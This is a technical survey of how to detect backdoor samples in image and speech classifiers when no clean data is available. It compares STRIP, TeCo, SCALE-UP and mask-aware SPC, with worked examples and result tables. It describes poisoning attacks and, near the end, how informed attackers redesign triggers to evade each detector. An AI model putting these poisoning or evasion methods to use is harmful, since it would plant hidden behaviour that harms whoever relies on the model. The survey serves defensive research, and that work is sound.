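# Output consistency and internal activations as signs of backdoor samples when no clean data is available

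## What is a backdoor sample, and what does it mean to have no clean reference data?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that produces an output chosen by an attacker whenever a particular pattern or change, called the trigger, appears in the input. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this with a street-sign classifier that misclassified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a special sticker on them. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker does not need access to the model. Adding about 50 altered pictures to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time.

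Ordinary testing misses such a rule because developers test on data that lacks the trigger. One family of defences therefore looks for backdoor samples, which are training or test inputs that carry the trigger. These detectors rely mainly on two signals, the stability of the model's output when the input changes and the model's internal activations. Many also need some data that the defender already knows is clean, which a defender who buys or scrapes a dataset may not have. Most of the research concerns image classifiers.

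### A patch in the corner

CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of colour photographs, has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 5,000 for each of ten classes such as "bird", "frog" and "truck". Suppose an attacker stamps a 3-by-3 black-and-white pattern into the corner of a few images from other classes and relabels them "bird". A model trained on this set learns to recognise the ten classes, but it also learns to associate the pattern with "bird", so it classifies a photograph of a truck with the pattern in its corner as a bird. The pattern is called the trigger, and "bird" is the target class.

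The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that consists of backdoor samples, and it can be very small. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, reproduced the patch attack on CIFAR-10 and found it very effective with about 75 backdoor samples, or 0.15% of the training set.

Turner and colleagues measure effectiveness by the attack success rate, the share of triggered test images from classes other than the target that the model assigns to the target class. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images that do not show birds. If the model classifies 8,910 of them as "bird" once they carry the pattern, the attack success rate is 99%. Turner and colleagues leave out the real birds because a model can classify those as "bird" without a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), gives a formula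 that averages over all test inputs, so even a clean model would score about 10% here.

Poisoning rates need similar care, since some authors measure them within the target class rather than over the whole training set. If an attacker relabels 500 images from other classes as "bird" in a training set of 50,000, the overall rate is 1%. But if there are 5,000 real bird images, the backdoor samples make up 9% of everything labelled "bird". At an overall rate of 10%, they make up half. The rate within the class is the relevant one for a detector that examines one class at a time.

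### Types of attack

Attacks vary in the form of the trigger, in what happens to the label, and in which inputs the backdoor works on. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, point out that researchers often mix up the type of trigger with the type of backdoor, although the same trigger can serve for several types of backdoor. Seven attack types recur in the literature on detection:

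- A patch trigger is a small fixed pattern, usually in a fixed place, as in the CIFAR-10 example.
- A blended trigger is a faint picture mixed into the image, so there need be no compact patch to find.
- A warped trigger bends the image slightly and adds no foreign content; the standard example is WaNet, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*.
- A sample-specific trigger differs from one image to the next, so that backdoor samples share no common pattern; the standard example is ISSBA, from Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*.
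- A feature-space style change gives the whole image a certain look, such as sunset light, which takes a different form in the pixels of each image; Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, call theirs DFST.
- Clean-label poisoning leaves a correct label on every altered image, so a person who compares label and picture sees no mismatch (the patch example, which changes labels, is dirty-label poisoning).
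- A source-specific backdoor, also called partial, works only on inputs from classes the attacker chose, so the trigger alone no longer decides the output.

The boundaries between attack types are not always clear. WaNet applies the same warp to every image, but *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) classes it as a sample-specific attack, presumably because the warp moves different pixels in different images.

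Stealthier attacks often have lower success rates or need more poisoned samples. On CIFAR-10, Gao, Peng and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 99.42% for the patch at a 1% poisoning rate, but 86.26% for ISSBA at the same rate. WaNet reached 91.31%, and only after they raised the rate to 5%. Clean-label attacks can still work with very few altered samples. *Narcissus* (2022) describes one that alters 0.05% of the training set, which would be 25 images on CIFAR-10.

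Weak attacks also make it less clear what counts as a backdoor sample, because a sample can carry the trigger even if the model never learned to respond to it. The usual definition includes such samples. Gao, Peng and colleagues think they should not count for detection, since they behave much like clean images. Under the usual definition, a detector that relies on the model's behaviour will miss some backdoor samples however good it is, but those misses may do little damage.

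### Cleaning a dataset and screening inputs

A defender may want to clean a training set before anyone uses it, or to screen individual inputs as they reach a deployed model. Both tasks differ from inspecting a model to decide whether it has a backdoor.

Cleaning suits a company that gathers data from many contributors and resells it, which is the case Gao, Peng and colleagues have in mind. The defender holds every training sample, can train any model on them, and has time to compare each sample with many others. At a poisoning rate of 1%, 99 in 100 samples are clean, but the defender does not know which ones.

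Screening gives the defender less to work with. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a "firewall" for a model that belongs to someone else. The defender in that paper can send inputs to the model and read the predicted labels, but cannot see the training data or the model's internals. The defender must judge each input quickly and individually, and without clean samples may have nothing to compare it with.

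### Two signals and one intuition

An output-consistency signal measures how stable the model's output is when the defender alters the input. In one example from *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) laid images of other digits over a handwritten 8, and the model's prediction changed with the overlay. When the same 8 carried a trigger, the model predicted 7, the target class, every time. Guo and colleagues brighten the image instead, and their score, scaled prediction consistency (SPC), is the share of brightened copies that keep the original label.

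An activation signal is a score computed from the model's internal activations. A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. In symbols, a_i = φ(w_i a_(i−1) + b_i), where a_i is the list of activations at layer i, w_i and b_i are values learned in training, and φ is a fixed non-linear function. The last list before the output serves as the model's summary of the image. The model labels both a real bird and a truck with the corner pattern "bird", but it may use different features for each, in which case their activations should differ. Many activation detectors assume that the activations of backdoor and clean samples of one class form distinct groups, an assumption known as latent separability.

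Both signals are based on the idea that the trigger dominates the prediction. If the corner pattern determines the model's output, then changing the rest of the picture should not change that output, as long as the pattern survives. The activations should likewise reflect the pattern more than the truck, so patched trucks and patched frogs should produce activations that are similar to each other and different from those of real birds.

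Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, tested how reliably a trigger sends images to the target class in a traffic sign classifier. When they put the trigger on random images that belonged to no class, at least 98.7% went to the target class, even if every backdoor sample in training had come from a single class. The trigger was less reliable on images from the real classes. In the same experiment, only 54.6% of triggered images across all classes went to the target when the backdoor samples came from one class, compared with 95.8% when they came from ten. Adding more samples from a single class helped much less, with 2,000 raising the share only to 67.1%. So the trigger easily determines the output when an image has no competing features, and it overrides a real traffic sign more reliably when the training data includes the trigger on a variety of signs.

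A source-specific backdoor takes advantage of this. In one that Tang and colleagues built, the model classified 97% of triggered images from the chosen class as the target class, compared with 12.1% of triggered images from other classes. The model has to take the picture's own content into account, so the intuition behind both signals weakens.

### Where clean data gets in

Clean reference data are samples the defender knows to be free of triggers. The main difficulty is knowing this, because looking at the images is not enough. In a test by Nguyen and Tran, people misjudged 38.6% of the warped images and 17.4% of the untouched ones. Researchers who assume a clean set usually assume a small one. Tang and colleagues tried sets between 1% and 10% of the size of the training set, and *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 images per class, or 300 for CIFAR-10.

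Such data can enter a detector in four places, and a method may avoid one and depend on another.

The most visible use of clean data is in computing the score. STRIP overlays clean held-out images on each input. SCR, an activation detector, approximates each sample's activations by a weighted average of those of clean images in the same class, then examines the difference. Even a crude use of clean data can help. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000, including 100 backdoor samples, by how badly each label fitted. The 300 worst fits included about 20 backdoor samples, where chance would have given fewer than one.

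A defender can also use clean data to set the threshold, the score above or below which the detector raises an alarm. Gao, Xu and colleagues measure how clean images score and set the threshold so that it would reject, say, 1% of them. This requires clean samples but no backdoor samples.

A detector can also depend on clean data less obviously, if its designer uses trusted images to choose layers or settings, even though those images don't appear in its formula. For example, STRIP's user has to decide how many overlays to make per input, and Gao, Xu and colleagues suggest adding more until the spread of scores on clean images stabilizes. *IBD-PSC* (2024), which amplifies some of the model's parameters and checks whether the prediction stays the same, requires a choice of how many layers to amplify.

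Finally, calibration puts scores on a common scale. Guo and colleagues found that clean images of some classes keep their label under brightening far more often than others, which makes them look suspicious. One version of their detector corrects each score using the average and spread from a few clean images per class. Detectors often use the same images for calibration and for setting thresholds. For example, *DetectViT* (2026), a detector for vision transformer networks, estimates the averages and spreads of its two scores on a calibration set and derives both thresholds from them.

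Claims that a method "needs no clean data" are worth checking against all four. Papers disagree, for example, about SPECTRE, an activation detector from 2021. Pal and colleagues list it as needing no clean data, while Gao, Peng and colleagues list it among the methods that rely on a reserved clean set. Yang and colleagues ran it without clean samples but gave it the target class and the number of backdoor samples, which a real defender would be unlikely to know.

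### Reading the scores

Two rates describe how well a detector works at a given threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of backdoor samples it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean samples it flags by mistake. In STRIP, the "false rejection rate" is the FPR and the "false acceptance rate" is 100% minus the TPR. Gao, Peng and colleagues call the TPR "detection accuracy".

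In a CIFAR-10 training set with 500 backdoor samples and 49,500 clean ones, a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 2% catches 475 backdoor samples and misses 25. It also discards 990 clean images, which make up about two thirds of what it flags. Whether the missed samples matter depends on the attack. At a TPR of 85%, 75 patched images would remain, which is roughly the number that was enough for Turner and colleagues to plant the backdoor.

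The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random backdoor sample scores higher than a random clean one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three backdoor samples score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four clean ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The backdoor sample scores higher in ten of the twelve backdoor-clean pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and Guo and colleagues count anything below 0.55 as a failure.

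With a threshold of 0.6, the same seven scores give a TPR of two thirds and an FPR of one quarter. Raising the threshold to 0.75 leaves the TPR unchanged and reduces the FPR to zero. The AUROC is 0.83 regardless of the threshold. A defender with no labelled samples cannot tell from the scores alone which threshold is better.

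## What does a model's output on altered copies of an input reveal?

STRIP overlays other images on an input, and SCALE-UP brightens it. Both flag inputs whose predictions stay unusually stable under these changes. TeCo adds ordinary image damage, such as blur or fog, and flags inputs whose predictions are much more stable under some kinds of damage than others.

### STRIP: overlaying other images

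In STRIP, Gao, Xu and colleagues blend each input with N different clean images, usually 100. The model returns a list of class probabilities for each blend, and STRIP computes the entropy of each list:

H_n = −Σ_i y_i log₂ y_i

Here y_i is the probability of class i. STRIP averages the N entropies and raises an alarm if the average is at or below a threshold.

Entropy measures the uncertainty of a model's output, here in bits. If a model with ten classes is certain of one class, the entropy is 0. If it splits its probability evenly between two classes, the entropy is 1, and if it splits it evenly over all ten, the entropy is about 3.32. The output should have high entropy when the input is a blend of a truck and a frog, and entropy near 0 when a trigger survives in the blend.

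STRIP computes the entropy of the model's prediction for each blend separately, so it measures how uncertain each prediction is, although it is usually described as a check on whether predictions vary from one overlay to the next. A model that predicted "frog" for one overlay and "ship" for the next, both with complete confidence, would score 0, the same as a model that predicted "bird" with complete confidence every time. STRIP therefore works only if blending lowers the model's confidence as well as changing its prediction. It also needs the class probabilities, which some services do not return.

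STRIP needs clean images to set its threshold as well as to make the overlays. The defender fits a normal distribution to the clean images' entropy scores and sets the threshold at the value that only 1% of them would fall below. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. This gives a threshold of about 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27, close to the 0.28 that Gao, Xu and colleagues report.

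A rough calculation shows how much STRIP's threshold depends on the images being clean. If 1% of them carried the trigger and scored 0, the same fit would give a threshold of about 0.23, still far above the scores of triggered images in that experiment. If 10% did, the lower mean and wider spread would push the threshold below zero, and STRIP would never raise an alarm.

STRIP worked very well against simple triggers in the original tests. At an FPR of 1%, it missed 1.85% of handwritten digits with a small square in the corner. It missed no triggered images on CIFAR-10 or on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. For one small CIFAR-10 trigger, the lowest entropy among 2,000 clean images was 0.029, and the highest among 2,000 triggered images was less than 0.00000001. When the trigger was 90% transparent, STRIP still missed only 0.1% of triggered images at an FPR of 0.5%.

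All these triggers were fixed patterns that worked on any image. Gao, Xu and colleagues also built a source-specific backdoor that made the model classify triggered images from seven CIFAR-10 classes as "horse". The entropies of clean and triggered images still had different distributions, but the researchers concluded that a defender without triggered examples could not exploit the difference. Such a backdoor depends on the content of the original picture as well as the trigger, and an overlay partly hides that content.

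Triggers that do not survive blending cause a similar problem. *STEP* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) tested STRIP on a speaker-recognition model by blending other recordings into each input. STRIP's AUROC was 0.9997 when the trigger was a fixed tone, but 0.762 when the trigger imitated the echo of a particular room. A tone remains audible under another voice, whereas an echo affects the whole recording and is easier to disrupt.

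### TeCo: comparing kinds of damage

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, set out to detect triggers from predicted labels alone. Their method, TeCo, needs no clean images to compute its score. It uses 15 standard kinds of image corruption, which fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather effects such as snow, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each kind has five levels of severity. The procedure is as follows:

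1. Record the model's label for the original image.
2. For each kind of corruption, raise the severity from 1 to 5 until the label changes, and write down that severity. If the label never changes, write down 6.
3. Compute the standard deviation of the 15 numbers, and flag the image if it exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a clean photograph of a truck loses its label at severity 3 under eight kinds of corruption and at severity 4 under the other seven. The standard deviation of these severities is about 0.5. A truck with a trigger might keep the label "bird" at every severity under eight kinds, each recorded as 6, and lose it at severity 1 under the other seven. Its standard deviation is about 2.5. With a threshold of 1, TeCo flags only the truck with the trigger.

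Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because triggers are simpler than real objects. Some corruptions destroy texture and others destroy structure. A photograph of a truck has plenty of both, so it degrades at a similar rate under most kinds of damage. A simple repeated pattern may survive one kind intact and disappear under another. Liu and colleagues consider this explanation likely but leave a formal theory to future work.

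Detection depends heavily on the variety of corruptions. Averaged over attacks, datasets and networks, noise alone gave an AUROC of 0.780 and digital effects alone gave 0.536. Pairs of groups that included noise reached at least 0.900, while pairs without it reached at most 0.756. Using all 15 kinds of corruption gave 0.945.

On CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate, TeCo's AUROC ranged from 0.868 to 0.953 across seven attacks. It was 0.911 on the patch attack, 0.915 on WaNet and 0.868 on ISSBA. TeCo's main strength is that its performance varies little across attacks, but this does not hold for every network. On a small vision transformer, its AUROC on the patch attack fell to 0.682.

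TeCo loses more accuracy than one would expect from these figures when its threshold is chosen without clean data. With a fixed threshold of 1, it classified about 79% of images correctly in a roughly even mix of clean and triggered ones. When Liu and colleagues instead used the score of a single clean image as the threshold, accuracy rose to 90% on convolutional networks and 86% on transformers. The gain was largest on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where accuracy on convolutional networks rose from 65% to 96%.

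TeCo also works poorly when the model has no backdoor. When Liu and colleagues applied a threshold from a backdoored traffic-sign model to a clean one, TeCo flagged about 55% of the clean images. They suggest checking the model for a backdoor before using TeCo on its inputs. TeCo is also weaker against "all-to-all" backdoors, in which the trigger moves every class to a different one instead of sending them all to a single target. Its average AUROC on traffic signs fell from 0.940 to 0.775 against these backdoors.

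The method needs a trigger that at least some corruptions can break. If a trigger survived all 15 corruptions at every severity, the list would contain only 6s, the standard deviation would be 0, and the image would look clean. On speech models, Wang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.228 for TeCo, which means that triggered recordings usually scored as cleaner than clean ones. They think their corruptions did more damage to ordinary speech than to the triggers. But they describe TeCo as a search for unusually high consistency, whereas Liu and colleagues look for uneven robustness, so a difference in implementation may explain part of the reversal. A defender could reverse the score, but would need labelled examples to know that this was necessary.

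*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) adapts STRIP and TeCo to models that label every pixel of an image and finds both ineffective.

### SCALE-UP: brightening the image

Guo and colleagues started from an earlier finding that making a trigger brighter does not weaken it and sometimes strengthens it. A defender does not know where the trigger is, so SCALE-UP brightens the whole image. It multiplies every pixel value by a number n and caps the result at the maximum brightness. In symbols, the SPC is

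SPC(x) = (number of n in S for which C(n·x) = C(x)) / |S|

where x is the image, C(x) is the model's label for it, S is the set of multipliers and |S| is how many there are. Guo and colleagues give S = {3, 5, 7, 9, 11} as an example.

Suppose the model labels a truck with a corner patch as "bird". The label is still "bird" at multipliers 3, 5, 7 and 9, but changes to "airplane" at 11. Four of the five labels match the original, so the SPC is 0.8. A clean truck might keep its label at 3 and then be labeled "ship" at 5, 7, 9 and 11, which gives an SPC of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, SCALE-UP flags the truck with the patch and accepts the clean one.

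With five multipliers, the score can take only six values: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Many images therefore have the same score, so the defender cannot adjust the FPR finely. If 8% of clean images scored 1, for example, no threshold could catch any backdoor samples at an FPR below 8%.

**The theorem.** Guo and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simplified model. They treat the network as a kernel regression, which predicts by taking a weighted average of the training labels. A training image x_i has the weight

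K(x, x_i) = exp(−2γ‖x − x_i‖²)

where γ is a positive constant, so images that resemble the input count for more. The training set has N_b clean samples and N_p backdoor samples, spread evenly over the classes. The theorem states that as N_p approaches N_b, the model assigns a triggered image to the target class at every multiplier n ≥ 1.

The proof compares each backdoor sample with its clean original. The two images differ only where the trigger is, and a triggered test image matches the backdoor version better there, so the backdoor version gets more weight. If there are as many backdoor samples as clean ones, the backdoor samples have more than half of the total weight, and the prediction is the target class. When n is greater than 1, the trigger pixels no longer match exactly, so the proof adds an assumption that certain differences between trigger and clean pixels average out to about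 zero.

Equal numbers of clean and backdoor samples mean a poisoning rate of about 50%, far above the 5–10% that Guo and colleagues used in their experiments. Many attacks need less than 1%. At a rate of 1%, there are 99 clean samples for every backdoor sample, so a slight advantage in each comparison is no longer enough. Guo and colleagues say the result also applies when a network overfits its backdoor samples, but the proof does not cover that case. The proof also leaves out the cap on brightness, which matters in practice.

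**Results.** The evidence for SCALE-UP is therefore mainly experimental. The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10 from Guo and colleagues, who made sure that every attack succeeded at least 97% of the time.

| Attack | SCALE-UP, no clean data | SCALE-UP, 100 clean images per class | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.989 |
| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 0.947 | 0.954 | 0.941 |
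| Physical patch (position and look vary) | 0.969 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| TUAP (clean-label, covers the whole image) | 0.816 | 0.830 | 0.671 |
| WaNet | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.475 |
| ISSBA | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.498 |
| Average | 0.928 | 0.933 | 0.758 |

SCALE-UP is about as good as STRIP on patch triggers and far better on WaNet and ISSBA, where STRIP does no better than guessing. Calibrating SCALE-UP with 1,000 clean images raises its average score by only 0.005, which is encouraging for a defender who has none. The comparison is not exact because Guo and colleagues trained the backdoored models differently for the setting with clean images.

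Not every alteration seems to work as well as brightening. When Guo and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise instead, the average AUROC fell from 0.928 to 0.724, and the AUROC on the ISSBA attack was 0.421. They suspect that faint triggers spread over the whole image are less robust to noise.

SCALE-UP also worked at lower poisoning rates than the theorem covers. When the poisoning rate for the patch attack was 0.4%, the model assigned fewer than 70% of triggered images to the target class. The AUROC was above 0.95 for the triggered images that fooled the model, and above 0.8 for all triggered images. Guo and colleagues nevertheless warn that detection may get sharply worse when an attack has a low success rate.

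The reported AUROC for a source-specific backdoor on CIFAR-10 is 0.971, compared with 0.617 for STRIP. The 0.971 is identical to SCALE-UP's score on the ordinary patch, and scores for the two attacks also match on Tiny ImageNet and for another detector in the comparison. An independent replication would be useful before anyone relies on the result.

Preprocessing can cancel the signal. Wang and colleagues applied SCALE-UP to speech by changing the volume, and its AUROC was 0.50 for all seven attacks. Their model first rescaled each recording to a standard level, which undid the change. On a system without this step, the AUROC was above 0.98. Image models usually apply the same fixed adjustment to every picture, so brightening still has an effect, but SCALE-UP would probably also fail on an image service that corrected exposure automatically.

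### What brightening does to the pixels

Software can store each pixel as a number between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). SCALE-UP replaces any value above 1 with 1, which can erase a trigger.

Pal and colleagues give the example of a blended trigger, which mixes 80% of the original image x with 20% of a random pattern t to produce x′ = 0.8x + 0.2t. If two neighbouring pixels have the same original brightness, and the pattern is white at one and black at the other, the trigger is the difference in brightness that blending creates between them.

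| Original brightness | Pixels with trigger | Multiplied by 3 | Multiplied by 5 | Multiplied by 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 0.60 and 0.40 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 0.1 (dark) | 0.28 and 0.08 | 0.84 and 0.24 | 1 and 0.40 | 1 and 0.88 |

In the mid-grey area, the trigger has vanished by a multiplier of 3. In the dark area, it becomes clearer before it fades. In one CIFAR-10 image that Pal and colleagues show, the blended trigger has almost disappeared at a multiplier of 7. The model then stops predicting the target class, so the backdoor sample gets a low SPC.

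A black-and-white patch survives better because pixel values of 0 and 1 stay the same at every multiplier. But the background turns white, so the white parts of the patch can blend into it.

The test can also err in the opposite direction and flag clean images. If a picture contains only pure black and pure white, multiplying it changes nothing, so its SPC is always 1. Guo and colleagues found that SCALE-UP may fail on handwritten digits and traffic signs, and they suspect that models overfit such simple data. The digits are mostly white strokes on black, so the arithmetic alone probably explains much of the problem for them. Dark photographs are also affected, because multiplication can make objects easier to recognise. At a multiplier of 11, an object with a brightness of 0.02 on a background of 0.08 becomes 0.22 on 0.88.

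Pal and colleagues found two less common causes of high scores among clean images. Sometimes brightening turns the image almost completely white, and the model happens to assign white images to the original class. In another case, brightening removed a cat from a photograph but left a yellow patch, and the model still predicted "cat". It also predicted "cat" when they placed the patch on a black image, but not when they placed it on another photograph.

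These problems had a large effect in their tests. Plain SPC had an AUROC of 0.832 on the patch trigger and 0.503, no better than guessing, on the blended trigger. *TED++* (2025) also describes the limit on pixel values as a natural weakness of SCALE-UP, and points to IBD-PSC, which scales the model's parameters instead. Pal and colleagues still used brightening but applied it to something different.

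### Mask-aware SPC

Their method, mask-aware SPC, cleans a training set. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and then scores every training image, without any clean images and without choosing a threshold. It makes two changes to each image before brightening it:

x^m = (x − τ) ⊙ m

The shift τ, set to 0.1, makes every pixel slightly darker. The mask m is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies each pixel by the number at the same position in the grid. Ideally, the mask keeps the part of the image where the trigger works and blacks out the rest.

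For example, the shift turns the table's mid-grey pixels from 0.60 and 0.40 into 0.50 and 0.30. At a multiplier of 3 they become 1 and 0.90, so a trace of the trigger remains. If the mask has a value of 0.1 at that position, the pixels become 0.05 and 0.03, and even a multiplier of 11 gives only 0.55 and 0.33. The mask also helps with clean images, because once it hides most of a dark truck, the model can no longer recognise the truck at any brightness and the label changes.

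The score measures how often the model gives the brightened, masked copies the same label as the original image. A match counts as +1 and a mismatch as −1, and the score is the average over the multipliers 2 to 12. If 8 of the 11 labels match, the score is (8 − 3)/11, or about 0.45. The method has a built-in threshold of 0 and flags an image that scores above it, which means that most labels matched. A score of exactly 0 is impossible because the number of multipliers is odd.

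Finding a good mask and identifying the samples that carry the trigger each depend on the other, so Pal and colleagues treat them as a two-level optimisation problem. Each image i has an indicator w_i, which is 1 if the method currently classifies the image as a backdoor sample and 0 otherwise.

The upper-level problem is to choose the indicators w_i that minimise Σ_i (1 − w_i) ℓ(x_i), where ℓ is the mask-aware score. Only images with w_i = 0 contribute to this sum, so minimising it means setting w_i = 1 for every image with a positive score.

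The lower level chooses the mask to minimise

(1/N) Σ_i w_i · (1/|S|) Σ_n D_KL( F(x_i) ‖ F(n·x_i^m) ) + λ‖m‖₁

N is the number of training images, F(x) is the model's list of class probabilities, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first part favours a mask that keeps the model's output stable when the suspected images are brightened. The second part penalises large masks, and λ sets its strength. The divergence replaces the count of matching labels because gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly, and a count changes in jumps.

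The method alternates between the levels. It starts with a mask of all ones, scores every image, and marks those with positive scores as suspects. It then adjusts the mask to suit the suspects and scores every image again. Pal and colleagues used four rounds on CIFAR-10.

The method can succeed even when few of its first suspects are backdoor samples. With the mask at all ones, it is close to plain SPC with a threshold of 0.5. For the blended trigger, plain SPC caught 12.7% of the backdoor samples and flagged 18.3% of the clean ones. In a training set of 50,000 with a poisoning rate of 10%, that is about 640 backdoor samples among some 8,900 suspects. The method still reached a TPR of 99.9%. This is likely because clean images keep their labels for many unrelated reasons, while backdoor samples share a pattern that one mask can preserve. Pal and colleagues do not prove that the procedure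 will find the trigger, and they call the alternation a compromise.

The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results. The poisoning rate was 10%, except for Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to reduce latent separability, which used 0.3%. STRIP used 100 clean images for its overlays. The last column gives the TPR and FPR of mask-aware SPC at its built-in threshold.

| Attack | Mask-aware SPC (AUROC) | Plain SPC (AUROC) | STRIP (AUROC) | TPR / FPR at 0 |
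|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.951 | 0.832 | 1.000 | 100% / 15.6% |
| Blended | 0.953 | 0.503 | 0.996 | 99.9% / 10.4% |
| Label-consistent | 0.954 | 0.925 | 0.989 | 99.6% / 14.3% |
| TUAP | 0.928 | 0.813 | 0.986 | 99.0% / 15.1% |
| Trojan (trigger computed from a network) | 0.955 | 0.769 | 0.995 | 100% / 10.2% |
| WaNet | 0.933 | 0.726 | 0.896 | 87.9% / 11.3% |
| DFST | 0.575 | 0.352 | 0.768 | not reported |
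| Adaptive-Blend | 0.905 | 0.331 | 0.138 | 90.4% / 12.0% |
| Average | 0.894 | 0.656 | 0.846 | |

Mask-aware SPC beats plain SPC on every attack, and the improvement is largest for Adaptive-Blend, from 0.331 to 0.905. Adaptive-Blend tries to remove latent separability, but mask-aware SPC does not rely on it.

Mask-aware SPC compares less favourably with STRIP, which does better on six of the eight attacks. Mask-aware SPC has the higher average only because of Adaptive-Blend. Without that attack, STRIP averages 0.947 and mask-aware SPC 0.893. A defender with 100 trusted images would often do better with STRIP, at least in these tests. The figures for WaNet differ widely from those of Guo and colleagues, who measured 0.918 for plain SPC and 0.475 for STRIP.

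Detection fails most clearly on DFST, where the mean AUROC is 0.575, barely above guessing, with a large standard deviation of 0.175 between runs. Pal and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible limitation. DFST's style change differs from image to image, so there may be no fixed region for a single mask to isolate.

The built-in threshold catches most backdoor samples but discards many clean images on CIFAR-10. At an FPR of 15.6%, it would discard about 7,000 of 45,000 clean images. For Adaptive-Blend, where a training set of 50,000 contains 150 backdoor samples, the method would catch about 136 of them but also flag nearly 6,000 clean images. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet200, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes, the FPR was below 1%.

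**Retraining.** Pal and colleagues also removed the flagged images and trained new models, which shows whether the missed samples still matter.

| Dataset and attack | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 100% | 0.5% | 88.4% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 100% | 3.9% | 88.3% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 98.5% | 32.9% | 88.2% | 79.4% |
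| Tiny ImageNet, patch | 99.2% | 0.1% | 53.0% | 54.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, blended | 99.8% | 32.4% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet200, patch | 100% | 0.1% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| ImageNet200, blended | 99.6% | 89.3% | 62.0% | 62.6% |

The patch backdoor disappeared on all three datasets, but the blended one survived on ImageNet200 with an attack success rate of 89.3%. The detector had an AUROC of 0.984 and had caught 93.5% of those backdoor samples, but the 6.5% it missed made up about 0.7% of the images in the new training set, which was enough to plant the backdoor again.

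The average for WaNet is misleading for a different reason. A mean of 32.9% and a standard deviation of 46.6 over three runs are consistent with the backdoor surviving almost completely in one run and disappearing in the other two. The method may therefore succeed in one run and fail in the next on the same kind of dataset, and a defender who does not know the trigger cannot easily tell which has happened.

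The CIFAR-10 models also lost between six and nine percentage points of accuracy, presumably because the method discarded so many clean images. Pal and colleagues note that a defender has options besides retraining, such as making the model unlearn the flagged samples.

### Attackers who know the defence

The papers introducing the four methods all test them against an attacker who knows how the detector works. The attacker had some success in every test, but with varying trade-offs.

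Gao, Xu and colleagues countered STRIP with a model in which clean and triggered images had similar entropies, so the usual threshold could not separate them. The attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time. However, clean images had entropies above 3.0, compared with about 1.1 normally for that dataset and trigger. A defender who knew the normal range would notice that something was wrong with the model, but could not tell which inputs carried the trigger.

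TeCo's results depended on the attack. An informed patch attack reduced its AUROC from 0.911 to between 0.576 and 0.675, but the attack success rate fell from 95% to between 30% and 74%. Liu and colleagues conclude that evading TeCo means sacrificing performance. That conclusion is less convincing for ISSBA, where the AUROC fell from 0.868 to 0.591 while the attack succeeded 92% of the time and clean accuracy dropped by only three percentage points. The same approach did not work on traffic signs or on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, where TeCo's AUROC stayed above 0.91.

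In Guo and colleagues' own test of SCALE-UP, the method failed to detect one backdoor, with an AUROC of 0.467, slightly worse than chance. Small amounts of random noise greatly reduced that backdoor's success rate but hardly affected an ordinary patch backdoor. Guo and colleagues suggest adding noise to inputs as a further defence, but they did not test an attacker who prepares for both brightening and noise.

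Pal and colleagues tested mask-aware SPC by giving the attacker a finished mask and letting the attacker redesign the trigger around it. On the model used for the redesign, the average score of triggered images fell from 0.99 to −0.72, well below the threshold, and the attack still succeeded every time. But the defender trains a new model on the poisoned data and finds a new mask. When Pal and colleagues repeated those steps, the AUROC was 0.955, about the same as for the ordinary patch. They report a standard deviation of 0.3333 over three runs, which must be an error, because three AUROCs of at most 1 cannot average 0.955 and vary that much. Their attacker could also change only the data, not how the defender trained the model.

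## What do a model's internal activations reveal?

With an activation detector, the defender looks inside the network instead, usually at one late layer, for samples whose activations are unusual for their class. (Some detectors for other kinds of network use attention weights instead.)

Most of these detectors assume latent separability. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every detector needs some assumption of this kind, and that an attacker who knows about this one can design an attack that violates it.

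### Why backdoor samples form a separate group

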